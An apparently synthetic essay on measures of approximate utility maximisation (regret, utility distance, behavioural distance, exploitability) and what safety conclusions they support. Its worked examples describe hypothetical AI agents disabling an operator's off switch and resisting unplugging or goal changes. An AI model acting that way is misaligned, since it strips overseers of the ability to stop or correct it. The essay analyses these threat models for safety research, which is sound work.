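# Four measures of approximate utility maximisation and the safety conclusions each supports

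## What does it mean to maximise utility, and what could "approximately" mean?

Expected utility maximisation is the standard model of rational choice in economics and decision theory. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI use it to model what a highly capable AI system would do. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A maximiser always takes an option with the highest expected utility.

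Suppose an agent gives its best outcome a utility of 1, a middling outcome 0.7 and its worst outcome 0. Gamble A offers an even chance of the best or the worst, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Gamble B offers the middling outcome with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56. A maximiser takes B. It would still take B if every utility were multiplied by 10 and increased by 3, which would give the gambles expected utilities of 8 and 8.6. But the gap between them would grow from 0.06 to 0.6, so a phrase like "within 0.1 of the best" has no meaning until the scale is fixed.

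An agent that acts more than once needs a longer vocabulary. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, defines a history as everything the agent has seen and done so far, and a policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from the history. A policy and a model of how the world responds to actions together fix a probability for every complete history h, from the first step to the last. The value of a policy π is the expected utility that it achieves:

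V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), summed over all complete histories h.

The utility function U may depend only on how the world ends up, or on the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions. This choice matters a good deal for the objection below.

The classical reason to expect an agent to fit the model is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Its four axioms are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences never run in a circle, that they do not reverse abruptly under small changes in probability, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. If an agent satisfies all four, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent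 ranks them, and this function is unique except for its scale and zero point. An agent with circular preferences is also open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. Levine suggests that competition may for this reason favour agents that look like maximisers. But he also considers it a serious drawback of the model that exact maximisation would take unlimited computing power. The agent would have to update its beliefs perfectly and search an exponentially large space of histories, so a physical system in a complicated world can only approximate maximisation.

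### Two conclusions about maximisers

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as power, resources and survival. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early version, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later refined into the instrumental convergence thesis, as *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so policies that secure them usually have higher value than policies that don't. A maximiser chooses the policy with the highest value, so it secures them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason to hold back. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess once unplugged.

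Goal preservation is the claim that an agent avoids changes to its own goals. A maximiser judges a proposed change to its utility function by the utility function it has now. The change would lead it to pursue different outcomes, which are nearly always worse by its present standard. The chess robot reappears in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where it resists an operator who wants to make it care about checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. In his talk, Omohundro allows three exceptions: a utility function that refers to its own stored copy, a utility function so large that parts of it are not worth storing, and an agent that visibly adopts a taste for retaliation to deter others. He thought the first two unlikely in practice and found the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting.

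Both claims concern maximisers. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent takes the best strategy available to it, with no allowance for error. Forecasts about real AI systems are more guarded. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to approximate rational economic behaviour, and in the talk he described full rationality as the limit of a process in which a system removes its own irrationalities where doing so does not take too many resources. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reports that some alignment researchers believe any sufficiently capable AI "will approximately be a coherent utility function maximizer". *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states a similar hypothesis, that AI systems will behave "more and more" as if they were maximising some utility function as they become far more capable than humans.

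This leaves a gap in the argument, because the premise is about approximate maximisers while the reasoning is about exact ones. Whether the conclusions carry over to approximate maximisers depends on what "approximately" means, which is harder to define than it seems.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

Every policy perfectly maximises some utility function. If the policy never randomises, one such function gives utility 1 to every complete history in which all of the agent's actions match the policy, and 0 to every other history. The policy then has value 1, the maximum, and any policy with some chance of acting differently has less. If the policy does randomise, a function that gives every history the same utility works, because all policies then have equal value.

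The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact in a well-known argument against the reasoning that a very capable AI will not leave itself open to exploitation, can therefore be described as an expected utility maximiser, and so will be dangerous. Shah argued that any behaviour fits that description. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, yet it seeks neither power nor survival. Coherence, in the sense of having preferences that fit the axioms, therefore does not entail goal-directed behaviour, and the argument for danger needs a further premise about what the agent cares about. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches much the same conclusion, but adds that if a system is already goal-directed to some minimal degree, the arguments do suggest some pressure towards more coherence.

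*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …*, a later post in Shah's line of argument, gives a more useful example than the twitching robot, which one might object nobody would build. It starts with a trading agent, A, that cares only about profit. A second agent, B, gets utility 1 when it does what A would do and 0 otherwise, so it trades exactly as well as A. B's utility function is then changed so that, in cases where A would break the law, B gets 1 for making no trade. B is then a competitive trader and a perfect maximiser with no incentive to trade illegally.

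The same post imagines how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous maximisers, would respond. He would expect agents that care about the state of the whole world to be easier to train than agents with preferences over their own actions, to outcompete them, and to emerge once AI systems do the research on AI. His case would rest on these expectations rather than on the theorem. They may well be right, but they are forecasts about which utility functions AI systems will have, and they depend on evidence about training and competition that no coherence theorem provides.

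If we can choose the utility function after watching the agent, every agent is at distance zero from a maximiser, so calling an agent "approximately" utility-maximising doesn't distinguish it from any other.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* when they designed a numerical measure of how far a system pursues a goal. Their measure is how much better than random guessing one can predict the system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of skill. In their example, a block of cheese is equally likely to lie to the left or right of a mouse. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the highest score possible with two actions. A mouse that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19. By the same formula, a mouse that always walks left, wherever the cheese is, scores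 0 for getting cheese and the full 0.69 for walking left.

MacDermott and colleagues state that, with a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions. They avoid this trivial result by measuring goals over variables that exclude the actions, such as states of the world, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Both methods require someone to decide which utility functions count.

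### Which utility functions should count?

There have been several attempts to say. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes through six candidate meanings of nearness to a maximiser and rejects four of them:

- The power to make the world more as one wants it. This is circular, unless one can say what the agent wants without looking at what it brings about.
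- A simpler implied utility function. Simplicity seems irrelevant: one person may want to maximise the value of their coins and another the total size of theirs, and it does not matter which goal is simpler.
- The degree to which the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. There are only four axioms, which leaves little room for degrees.
- The resources that the agent loses by violating the axioms. One can redescribe any such loss as money well spent on something the agent likes.

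The objection about the axioms overlooks how often an agent breaks them, which could be once in a million choices or in every choice. The objections about wants and lost resources are stronger, but they apply only when the agent's values are unspecified. Once those values are specified, the agent's success at getting what it values is a good measure, and so is the amount of resources it loses for nothing.

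The post is more favourable to the two remaining candidates, consistency of preferences over time and robustness to small disturbances. Someone who prefers a red apple in odd hours and a green one in even hours will pay to swap them every hour. An agent whose preferences flip with very subtle changes in its surroundings will not get what it wants in a noisy world. Consistency over time is too weak by itself. Suppose each chess program has a utility function that is just a table of the moves it makes. Then Deep Blue, the IBM machine of the 1990s, is as good a maximiser as Stockfish, a far stronger modern program. The post therefore combines the two requirements, in the hope of narrowing the class of utility functions until the one that fits the agent best, meaning the one under which its observed choices waste least, is one that only a very capable agent could maximise.

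The combination may not work either. A reader of the post pointed out that people buy food when hungry and stop when full, and take the train to work in the morning and home in the evening, without falling victim to a money pump. A preference that seems to change over time may be a steady preference over more finely described outcomes.

Other restrictions have similar problems. In the comments on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter considered three and gave up on all of them. Requiring low complexity would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring utility to depend only on states of the world would also exclude them, because people care about entire histories and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that humans be able to understand the utility function would exclude an AI that extrapolates the values of an octopus, because the result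 could be too alien for a human to understand.

None of these restrictions gives a clear boundary. It is more reliable to specify one utility function, with its scale, before asking how close an agent comes to maximising it. For a trained AI system, Levine warns against assuming that the reward its developers used in training is the system's own goal, because trained systems often do not pursue their reward, especially in conditions unlike those of training.

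### The off-switch example

To illustrate the definitions, suppose an AI agent manages an industrial plant for a fixed period. Its utility is 1 if the plant runs to the end of the period and 0.2 if the operators switch the plant off early. The operators will press the off switch with probability 0.05. Before the period begins, the agent can disable the switch or leave it alone. Disabling it is certain to work and does not itself reduce utility. The agent knows all of these numbers, so mistaken beliefs play no part in its choice.

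If the agent disables the switch, the plant runs to the end and the value is 1. If the agent leaves the switch alone, the value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, so a maximiser disables the switch. The utility function contains nothing about switches or operators, so disabling the switch is only a means to higher utility. This is a very small example of instrumental convergence.

The difference of 0.04 is the margin of disabling the switch. The margin of an action is how much less value the best policy that avoids it achieves than the best policy overall. Here it equals the probability that the operators intervene, 0.05, times the utility at stake when they do, 0.8. The maximiser strictly prefers to disable the switch, but it would lose little by leaving the switch working.

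The results in the example depend on the choice of utility function. A different function could give 1 to every history in which the agent leaves the switch alone and 0 to every other history. An agent that leaves the switch alone would maximise that function perfectly, even though it falls 0.04 short when utility is measured by what happens to the plant.

### Four ways of being approximate

People say an agent "approximately" maximises utility when its scores, its goals, its actions or its losses to traders are close to a maximiser's.

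Regret is the best achievable value minus the value the agent's policy achieves. A policy is ε-optimal when its regret is at most ε under a stated utility function. The plant agent that leaves the switch alone has a regret of 0.04.

Utility distance measures how far an agent's utility function is from the intended one, assuming the agent maximises its own function exactly. It is the largest difference between the two functions on any outcome. For example, if the agent's function assigns an early stop a utility of 0.3, the intended function assigns it 0.2, and the two agree on every other outcome, the utility distance is 0.1.

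Behavioural distance compares an agent's actions and their consequences with those of a maximiser. Each one's policy produces a probability distribution over complete histories, and the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event (the total variation distance). An agent that disables the switch 99 times in 100, and otherwise leaves it alone, is at distance 0.01 from one that always disables it. Comparing histories matters because, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, two policies can prescribe the same action in almost every situation and still lead to quite different situations if they differ in the very first action.

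Exploitability is the most that a specified class of traders can extract from the agent. The standard of comparison is a maximiser that values money, which loses nothing to a money pump. A plant agent that pays a contractor to disable the switch, then pays again to have it restored, has lost two fees and is back where it started. We can count those fees without knowing how the agent values the plant, as long as it values money and we have specified the available trades.

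## Does an agent that scores almost the maximum act like a maximiser?

An agent that scores almost the maximum does not necessarily act like a maximiser. The plant agent that leaves its off switch alone scores 0.96 out of a possible 1, yet it does the opposite of what a maximiser would do. What a high score tells us about behaviour depends on how far the agent may fall short of the maximum, how much is at stake in the choice that interests us, and how we measure the shortfall. The definition of ε-optimality does not fully specify that measure.

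### Choices hidden in the definition

A policy π is ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V* − ε, where V* is the best achievable value. Some authors instead require V(π) ≥ (1 − δ)V*, so the agent may lose at most a fraction δ of the best value.

Additive and proportional limits on loss can permit different behaviour when the best value is small. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent completes a task and 0 otherwise, and even the best policy succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. An additive loss of 0.01 permits an agent that never succeeds, whereas a proportional loss of 0.01 requires a success rate of at least 0.0099. But proportional loss needs a natural zero point, which a probability of success has and most utility functions don't. Leaving the off switch alone loses 4% of the best value of 1, but adding 9 to every utility reduces the loss to 0.4% without changing the agent's preferences.

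Additive loss is unaffected by that change, but it still depends on the scale, which can differ even between similar agents. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents that receive a utility between 0 and 1 at every step and discount the future, so that a reward one step later counts only γ times as much. Such an agent can achieve at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A loss of 1 is a tenth of the maximum in the first case and a hundredth in the second, so the paper recommends judging losses against the maximum.

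Whether a plan counts as almost optimal also depends on when the loss is measured. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) gives the example of a single player who chooses in every period between continuing, which loses nothing, and stopping, which loses 1 unit of utility. The best policy is never to stop. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the player plans to stop 44 periods from now. Measured from the start, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴, or slightly less than 0.01, so the plan is ε-optimal for an ε of 0.01. Measured in the period when the player stops, the loss is 1, so stopping is not ε-optimal for the same ε.

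The economist Roy Radner's definition applies to the agent's choices after every history but discounts each loss back to the start. Mailath and his co-authors contrast this with their own definition, which measures the loss at the moment of choice and requires the player to carry on forever for any ε below 1. The difference is worse for agents that can modify themselves, because Tětek and colleagues prove that such agents' worst-case loss in later periods can grow exponentially.

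Low probability can make a large loss count for little, just as discounting does. If a situation arises with probability 0.001 and utilities lie between 0 and 1, nothing the agent does there can lower its expected utility, measured from the start, by more than 0.001. An agent with an ε of 0.001 may therefore do anything in that situation. A guarantee about rare emergencies has to require a small loss after every history, including those the agent will probably never reach.

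Finally, the loss can be required to be small under one utility function or under every function in a class. An agent can score highly on one goal while knowing almost nothing about anything irrelevant to it. Scoring highly on every goal in a large class is much harder, and has consequences that scoring highly on one goal does not.

### When ε-optimality forces an action

The margin of disabling the off switch is 0.04, so if ε is 0.04 or more, an agent that never touches the switch and an agent that always disables it are both ε-optimal. For any smaller ε, an ε-optimal agent must disable the switch at least some of the time.

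In general, ε-optimality requires an action only when ε is below that action's margin. Every policy that avoids the action has regret of at least the margin, so none is ε-optimal when ε is below the margin. When ε is at least the margin, the best policy that avoids the action is ε-optimal.

Even then, the agent may take the action only part of the time. If the plant agent disables the switch with probability q, its regret is 0.04 × (1 − q). An ε of 0.01 therefore requires q to be at least 0.75, and an ε of 0.02 requires q to be at least 0.5. If an action is available only at the start, the agent must take it with probability at least 1 − ε/m, where m is the margin.

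If the operators press the switch with probability p, the margin of disabling it is 0.8 × p, so the agent's incentive to stop them grows as they become more likely to intervene. An agent with an ε of 0.01 is free to leave the switch alone as long as p is at most 0.0125. Any theorem that extends power-seeking results from optimal to ε-optimal agents therefore has to set ε relative to the problem.

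A larger ε does not necessarily make an agent safer. Suppose that disabling the switch reduces utility by 0.05, perhaps because it damages the plant. Disabling it is then worth 0.95 and leaving it alone is still worth 0.96, so a maximiser leaves it alone. An agent with an ε of 0.01 may disable it anyway. A larger ε weakens any argument that the agent won't disable the switch as much as it weakens the argument that it will. The agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses among the options within ε of the maximum, which ε-optimality does not specify.

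The allowance also applies to all the agent's choices taken together. If one agent manages ten such plants and its utility is the sum over all ten, an ε of 0.04 lets it leave only one switch alone. To leave all ten alone, it needs an ε of 0.4, which is still only 4% of the new maximum of 10.

### Small losses with large effects in economics

Economists have long studied agents who accept slightly less than the maximum. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs, and an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε. Radner's 1980 paper, reissued online as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009), applied ε-equilibrium to firms that compete over a fixed number of periods. If the firms play nearly their best responses, and the industry lasts long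 enough compared with the number of firms, a cartel can survive for any given length of time. If there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

Mailath and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. If the players know which round is last, the only exact equilibrium is to defect in every round. Defecting earns more in the last round whatever has happened before, so it also earns more in the round before that, and so on back to the start.

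Suppose instead that each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, for a gain of 1. If the game has 460 rounds and γ is 0.99, that gain is worth slightly less than 0.01 at the start, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. The players cooperate for all 460 rounds and earn a discounted total of about 198 each, where exact maximisers would earn nothing. But if one measures the loss when the last round arrives, cooperation is impossible for any ε below 1.

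The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made a related argument in 1985 to explain how changes in demand cause recessions. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* places their "near rational" agents between the full optimisation of classical models and the outright irrationality of Keynesian ones. A firm that keeps its old price after demand changes loses little, because profit is almost flat around the best price. If a price 1% away from the best one reduces profit by 0.01%, a price 10% away reduces it by about 1%. But when many firms keep their old prices, output and employment can change considerably.

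Near any smooth maximum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best choice, so the distance allowed by a permitted loss of ε shrinks only with the square root of ε. Cutting the permitted loss by a factor of 100 cuts the allowed distance by a factor of 10.

### When "almost" does imply "near"

Anderson (1986), in *"Almost" implies "near"*, proves a general principle that seems to contradict all this. He sets up a formal language for saying that an object almost satisfies a property, and shows that any object that does so in this sense is near one that satisfies the property exactly. He applies the principle to commuting matrices, fixed points, competitive equilibria and differential equations, among other things.

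The principle applies to maximisation when value changes continuously with the policy and the set of policies is compact, meaning that any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. Then for every distance η > 0, there is some ε > 0 such that every ε-optimal policy lies within η of an optimal one.

The proof uses the set of policies that are at least η from every optimal policy. If this set is empty, any ε will do. Otherwise, by compactness and continuity, one policy in the set has the highest value there, and that value is below V* because the policy isn't optimal. Any ε smaller than the difference between V* and that value excludes the whole set, so every ε-optimal policy is within η of an optimal one.

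Anderson's general principle is consistent with the off-switch example because ε depends on the problem. *Nash Equilibrium for Sparse Games Part Deux* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, illustrates this with the roots of polynomials, the numbers at which a polynomial equals zero. A number that makes a polynomial almost zero need not be near a root. For instance, x² + 0.0001 is only 0.0001 at x = 0, but it has no real root. A tolerance below 0.0001 would have avoided the error, but a different polynomial would need a different tolerance. Similarly, no single ε works for all the plants, because the margin of 0.8 × p approaches zero as the probability of intervention p does. Anderson's principle doesn't provide a formula for ε, though he shows in one example how to relate the size of the failure to the distance from an exact solution.

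If a problem has finitely many actions, observations and steps, it has finitely many deterministic policies, so we can say exactly how small ε has to be. Let g be the difference between V* and the value of the best deterministic policy that isn't optimal. (If all deterministic policies are optimal, there is nothing to prove.) Any deterministic policy with regret below g must be optimal, because no deterministic policy has a value between V* − g and V*.

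A randomising policy is equivalent to choosing a non-randomising policy at random at the start and following it. If the probability of choosing a suboptimal policy is w, the regret is at least w × g, so w is at most ε/g for an ε-optimal agent. Whenever ε is below g, the agent's behavioural distance from some optimal policy is also at most ε/g, since the two differ only when the agent chooses a suboptimal policy. In the off-switch example g is 0.04, so an ε of 0.01 gives a distance of at most 0.25, which agrees with the earlier result that the agent must disable the switch at least 75% of the time.

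Mailath and colleagues prove that in finite games, once ε is small enough, the ε-equilibria without randomisation are exactly the strategies that remain best responses after every history. At that point, it makes no difference whether one measures losses from the start of the game or at the moment of choice. Radner's cartels survive only because he lets the number of periods grow as ε falls.

In a large problem, ε can need to be very small to guarantee exact optimality. Suppose an agent sees the results of 20 coin flips before it makes a choice that matters. Any particular sequence of flips has a probability of about one in a million, so a policy that errs after just one sequence has a regret of at most about one in a million, and ε must be even smaller to rule that policy out. Such an error hardly changes the agent's overall behaviour. A choice that comes up in every history and has a small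 margin, like the one about the switch, is more worrying, and there the action's own margin is more informative than g.

Without continuity or compactness, there may be no guarantee at all. In another example from Mailath and colleagues, a single player can stop at any time t and collect a prize of γ⁻ᵗ − γᵗ. Discounted to the start, the prize is worth 1 − γ²ᵗ. Waiting one more period is always better, so there is no best time to stop. With a γ of 0.9, a player who waits 22 periods comes within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1. As ε shrinks, the player has to wait longer to come within ε of that limit. These increasingly good policies therefore approach the policy of waiting forever, which collects nothing, the worst possible result.

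Convergence fails here because the prize grows. If rewards are bounded and the player discounts the future, two policies that agree for long enough have almost the same value. Then, as ε goes to zero, any converging sequence of ε-optimal policies has an optimal policy as its limit.

### Approximating the value or the structure of a solution

In computational cognitive science, Iris van Rooij and her collaborators distinguish between approximating the value of the best solution (its score) and approximating its structure (here, the agent's behaviour). For example, a driver can reach the far side of a lake by a 100 km road along the north shore or a 101 km road along the south shore. The southern route approximates the value of the best solution to within 1%, but it shares no road with the northern one, so it doesn't approximate its structure at all.

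The distinction matters in that field because many theories describe the mind as computing the best answer to some problem, such as the most probable explanation of what a person sees. Computing that answer exactly is often infeasible, and a common reply is that the mind only approximates it. Kwisthout and van Rooij object that even approximating many of these computations is intractable (NP-hard), meaning that the time needed grows unrealistically fast with the size of the problem unless the inputs are restricted. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) discuss the same difficulty for rational analysis, which explains human capacities as optimal solutions to the problems people face.

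Predicting what people do requires an approximation of structure, but evidence that people score well supports only an approximation of value. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three interpretations of the idea that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with all of them. Claims that an AI system approximates a maximiser raise a similar question. Evidence that the system performs well supports an approximation of value, but predicting that it will disable its off switch requires an approximation of structure.

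### What low regret over many goals implies

We can conclude much more about an agent that does well on many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent with low enough regret on a varied enough set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was trained or whether its preferences satisfy any axioms.

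They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. They also assume that an action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and that every state can be reached from every other. The simplest goals are to bring about certain states or actions now, in the next step or eventually. More complex goals are sequences of these simple goals, or several sequences joined with "or", so that completing any one of them is enough. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

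The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomising. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, which makes δ a proportional loss. The theorem then states that, for any n above 1, one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

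For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 201 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The proof works by asking the agent to bet, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a clear version. Suppose we want to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can start with one action and then, over 100 tries of a in s, land in s′ at most k times. Or it can start with a different action and land in s′ more than k times. Its first action reveals which alternative it has chosen. If the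 true probability is 0.3, landing in s′ more than 10 times is very likely and more than 50 times very unlikely. As we raise k, a competent agent therefore switches from the second alternative to the first at around 30, which gives an estimate of about 0.3.

Under the margin rule, low regret guarantees the better choice only if the bet's margin, the difference between the chances of the two alternatives, is large enough. With a δ of 0.1, the agent may choose the worse alternative only if its chance is at least 90% of the better one's. Since the two chances add up to 1, that can happen only when the better one's chance is below about 0.53. A single bet might have a negligible margin, but a series of bets is bound to include some with large margins, and the agent's choices on those locate the probability.

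Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal concerning only the next step while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Agents with longer-term goals may still know little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, a depth of 201 and a δ of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the transition is possible.

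The requirement of low regret on every goal may be stronger than necessary, since the proof uses only a small subset of the goals. Richens and his co-authors also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth at which the agents still performed well on average. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

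Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half, because an agent can flip a coin between the two alternatives and achieve a success rate of one half, which is always at least half of the best achievable, without knowing anything about the odds. The bound is also weaker: for a probability of 0.5, a depth of 201 and a δ of 0.1, it is about 0.08 instead of 0.053.

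Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts that Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that low regret across many changes to the environment requires an approximate causal model. The 2026 paper argues that when an agent isn't told which task or environment it faces, the information must be in its memory.

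Because the class of goals is fixed in advance, these theorems avoid the objection that every policy maximises some utility function. But they are about what the agent knows, and the experimenter supplies the goals. They also don't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

An agent could meet the standard for the goal of keeping the plant running, know exactly how likely the operators are to intervene, and still leave the switch alone. Over one period it would succeed with probability 0.95 instead of 1, which is within a δ of 0.05. If the goal were to keep the plant running without interruption for 20 such periods, its chance of success would fall to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and an agent with a δ of 0.05 could no longer leave the switch alone throughout. A small chance of failure in each period can therefore add up to a large one over a long goal. The world-model theorem assumes that every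 state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover the case that matters most for safety, a permanent shutdown from which the plant could never restart.

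## What follows if an agent exactly maximises a slightly wrong utility function?

Suppose developers intend an AI system to maximise a utility function U, but the system they build maximises a slightly different function Û. If the two functions are close on every outcome, the system provably loses little utility as measured by U. But even a small difference between the functions can reverse what the system does.

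### The basic bound

Suppose U and Û differ by at most δ on every outcome. Because value is an average of utilities, a policy's value under Û, written V̂, is within δ of its value under U, written V. Let π* be the best policy under U and π̂ the best under Û. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − δ ≥ V̂(π*) − δ ≥ V(π*) − 2δ.

The first and last steps use the fact that V and V̂ differ by at most δ. The middle step holds because no policy does better than π̂ under Û. The agent therefore loses at most 2δ under U, so it is ε-optimal for U with ε = 2δ. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove the results used in this argument as lemmas in *STARC*, a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions.

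No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose U gives two options utilities of 1 and 0.8, and δ is 0.1. Û may then give both 0.9, so the agent is indifferent between them and may take the worse one, at a loss of 0.2.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, utility usually comes step by step from a reward function. With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If two reward functions differ by at most δ at every step, their discounted totals differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − γ). The loss from maximising the wrong one is therefore at most 2δ/(1 − γ). For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 2, which is 2% of the maximum possible total of 100.

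Conversely, an agent can have very low regret without maximising any utility function close to the intended one. Suppose an emergency arises with probability 0.001, the right response yields a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the agent always responds wrongly. Its regret is only 0.001. For the wrong response to maximise Û, its outcome must have at least as much utility under Û as the right response's outcome, so Û must differ from U by at least 0.5 on one of the two outcomes.

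### Why it matters what counts as an outcome

The off-switch example shows how much depends on what the utility function is allowed to take into account. There are three possible histories:

- the agent disables the switch and the plant runs to the end (U = 1);
- the agent leaves the switch alone and the plant runs to the end (U = 1);
- the agent leaves the switch alone and the operators stop the plant (U = 0.2).

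Suppose first that Û can assign a different value to each of the three histories. The worst case for disabling the switch is a Û that is δ lower than U on the first history and δ higher on the other two. Under Û, disabling is then worth 1 − δ and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.96 + δ, so the agent is certain to disable the switch only if δ < 0.02, which is half the margin of 0.04. The same holds for any action with margin m. If δ < m/2, the 2δ bound keeps the agent's regret below m, so the agent can't avoid the action altogether.

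Now suppose that only the plant's final condition counts. Û gives a utility of a to a full run and b to an early stop, whatever the agent did to the switch. Disabling the switch has expected utility a and leaving it alone has expected utility 0.95a + 0.05b, so the agent disables it whenever a > b. Since a is at least 1 − δ and b is at most 0.2 + δ, a must exceed b when 1 − δ > 0.2 + δ, or δ < 0.4.

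The threshold for final conditions is 0.4, which is 20 times the threshold for histories, and it doesn't depend on how likely the operators are to intervene. If they intervened with probability 0.001 instead of 0.05, the threshold for histories would fall to 0.0004.

So the claim that slightly misaligned maximisers will disable their off switches is robust only if their utility functions ignore how the plant came to keep running. Suppose Û includes a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch. Û is then within 0.05 of U, but disabling the switch scores 0.01 lower than leaving it alone, as it did when disabling it damaged the plant, so the agent leaves the switch alone. A utility function that depends only on the plant's final condition could not include this penalty.

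The same small difference can also make an agent less safe. If the developers' utility function includes the penalty and the agent's omits it, the agent disables a switch that the developers wanted it to leave alone. This loses only 0.01 by the developers' utility function, well within the bound of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Developers who care about keeping control might reasonably set the penalty much higher than 0.05, but then omitting it would no longer be a small error, and the 2δ bound would be correspondingly weaker.

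### Closeness without agreement

Even when δ is very small, two utility functions can rank outcomes in opposite orders. Multiplying the plant's utilities by 0.01 makes a full run worth 0.01 and an early stop worth 0.002. The negative of this function gives them −0.01 and −0.002. The two functions differ by at most 0.02, yet one ranks a full run higher and the other an early stop. Skalse and colleagues point out that, for any reward function R that isn't constant, a small enough ε makes ε × R and −ε × R as close as one likes, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Conversely, R and 1,000 × R can be very far apart while ranking all policies in the same order.

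The 2δ bound still holds in these cases, but it is useless because it allows a loss of 0.04 in a problem where the best outcome is worth only 0.01. A useful distance between reward functions must not depend on their scale or on any other feature that never affects the ranking of policies.

The distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, called STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison), do this in three steps.

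The first step removes two kinds of difference that never change the ranking. One, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole history only the term for the initial state remains, which no policy can influence. The other moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 1 for both.

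One way to remove both differences is to choose any fixed policy and replace the reward for each action with how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. Reward functions that differ only in the two ways above give identical values.

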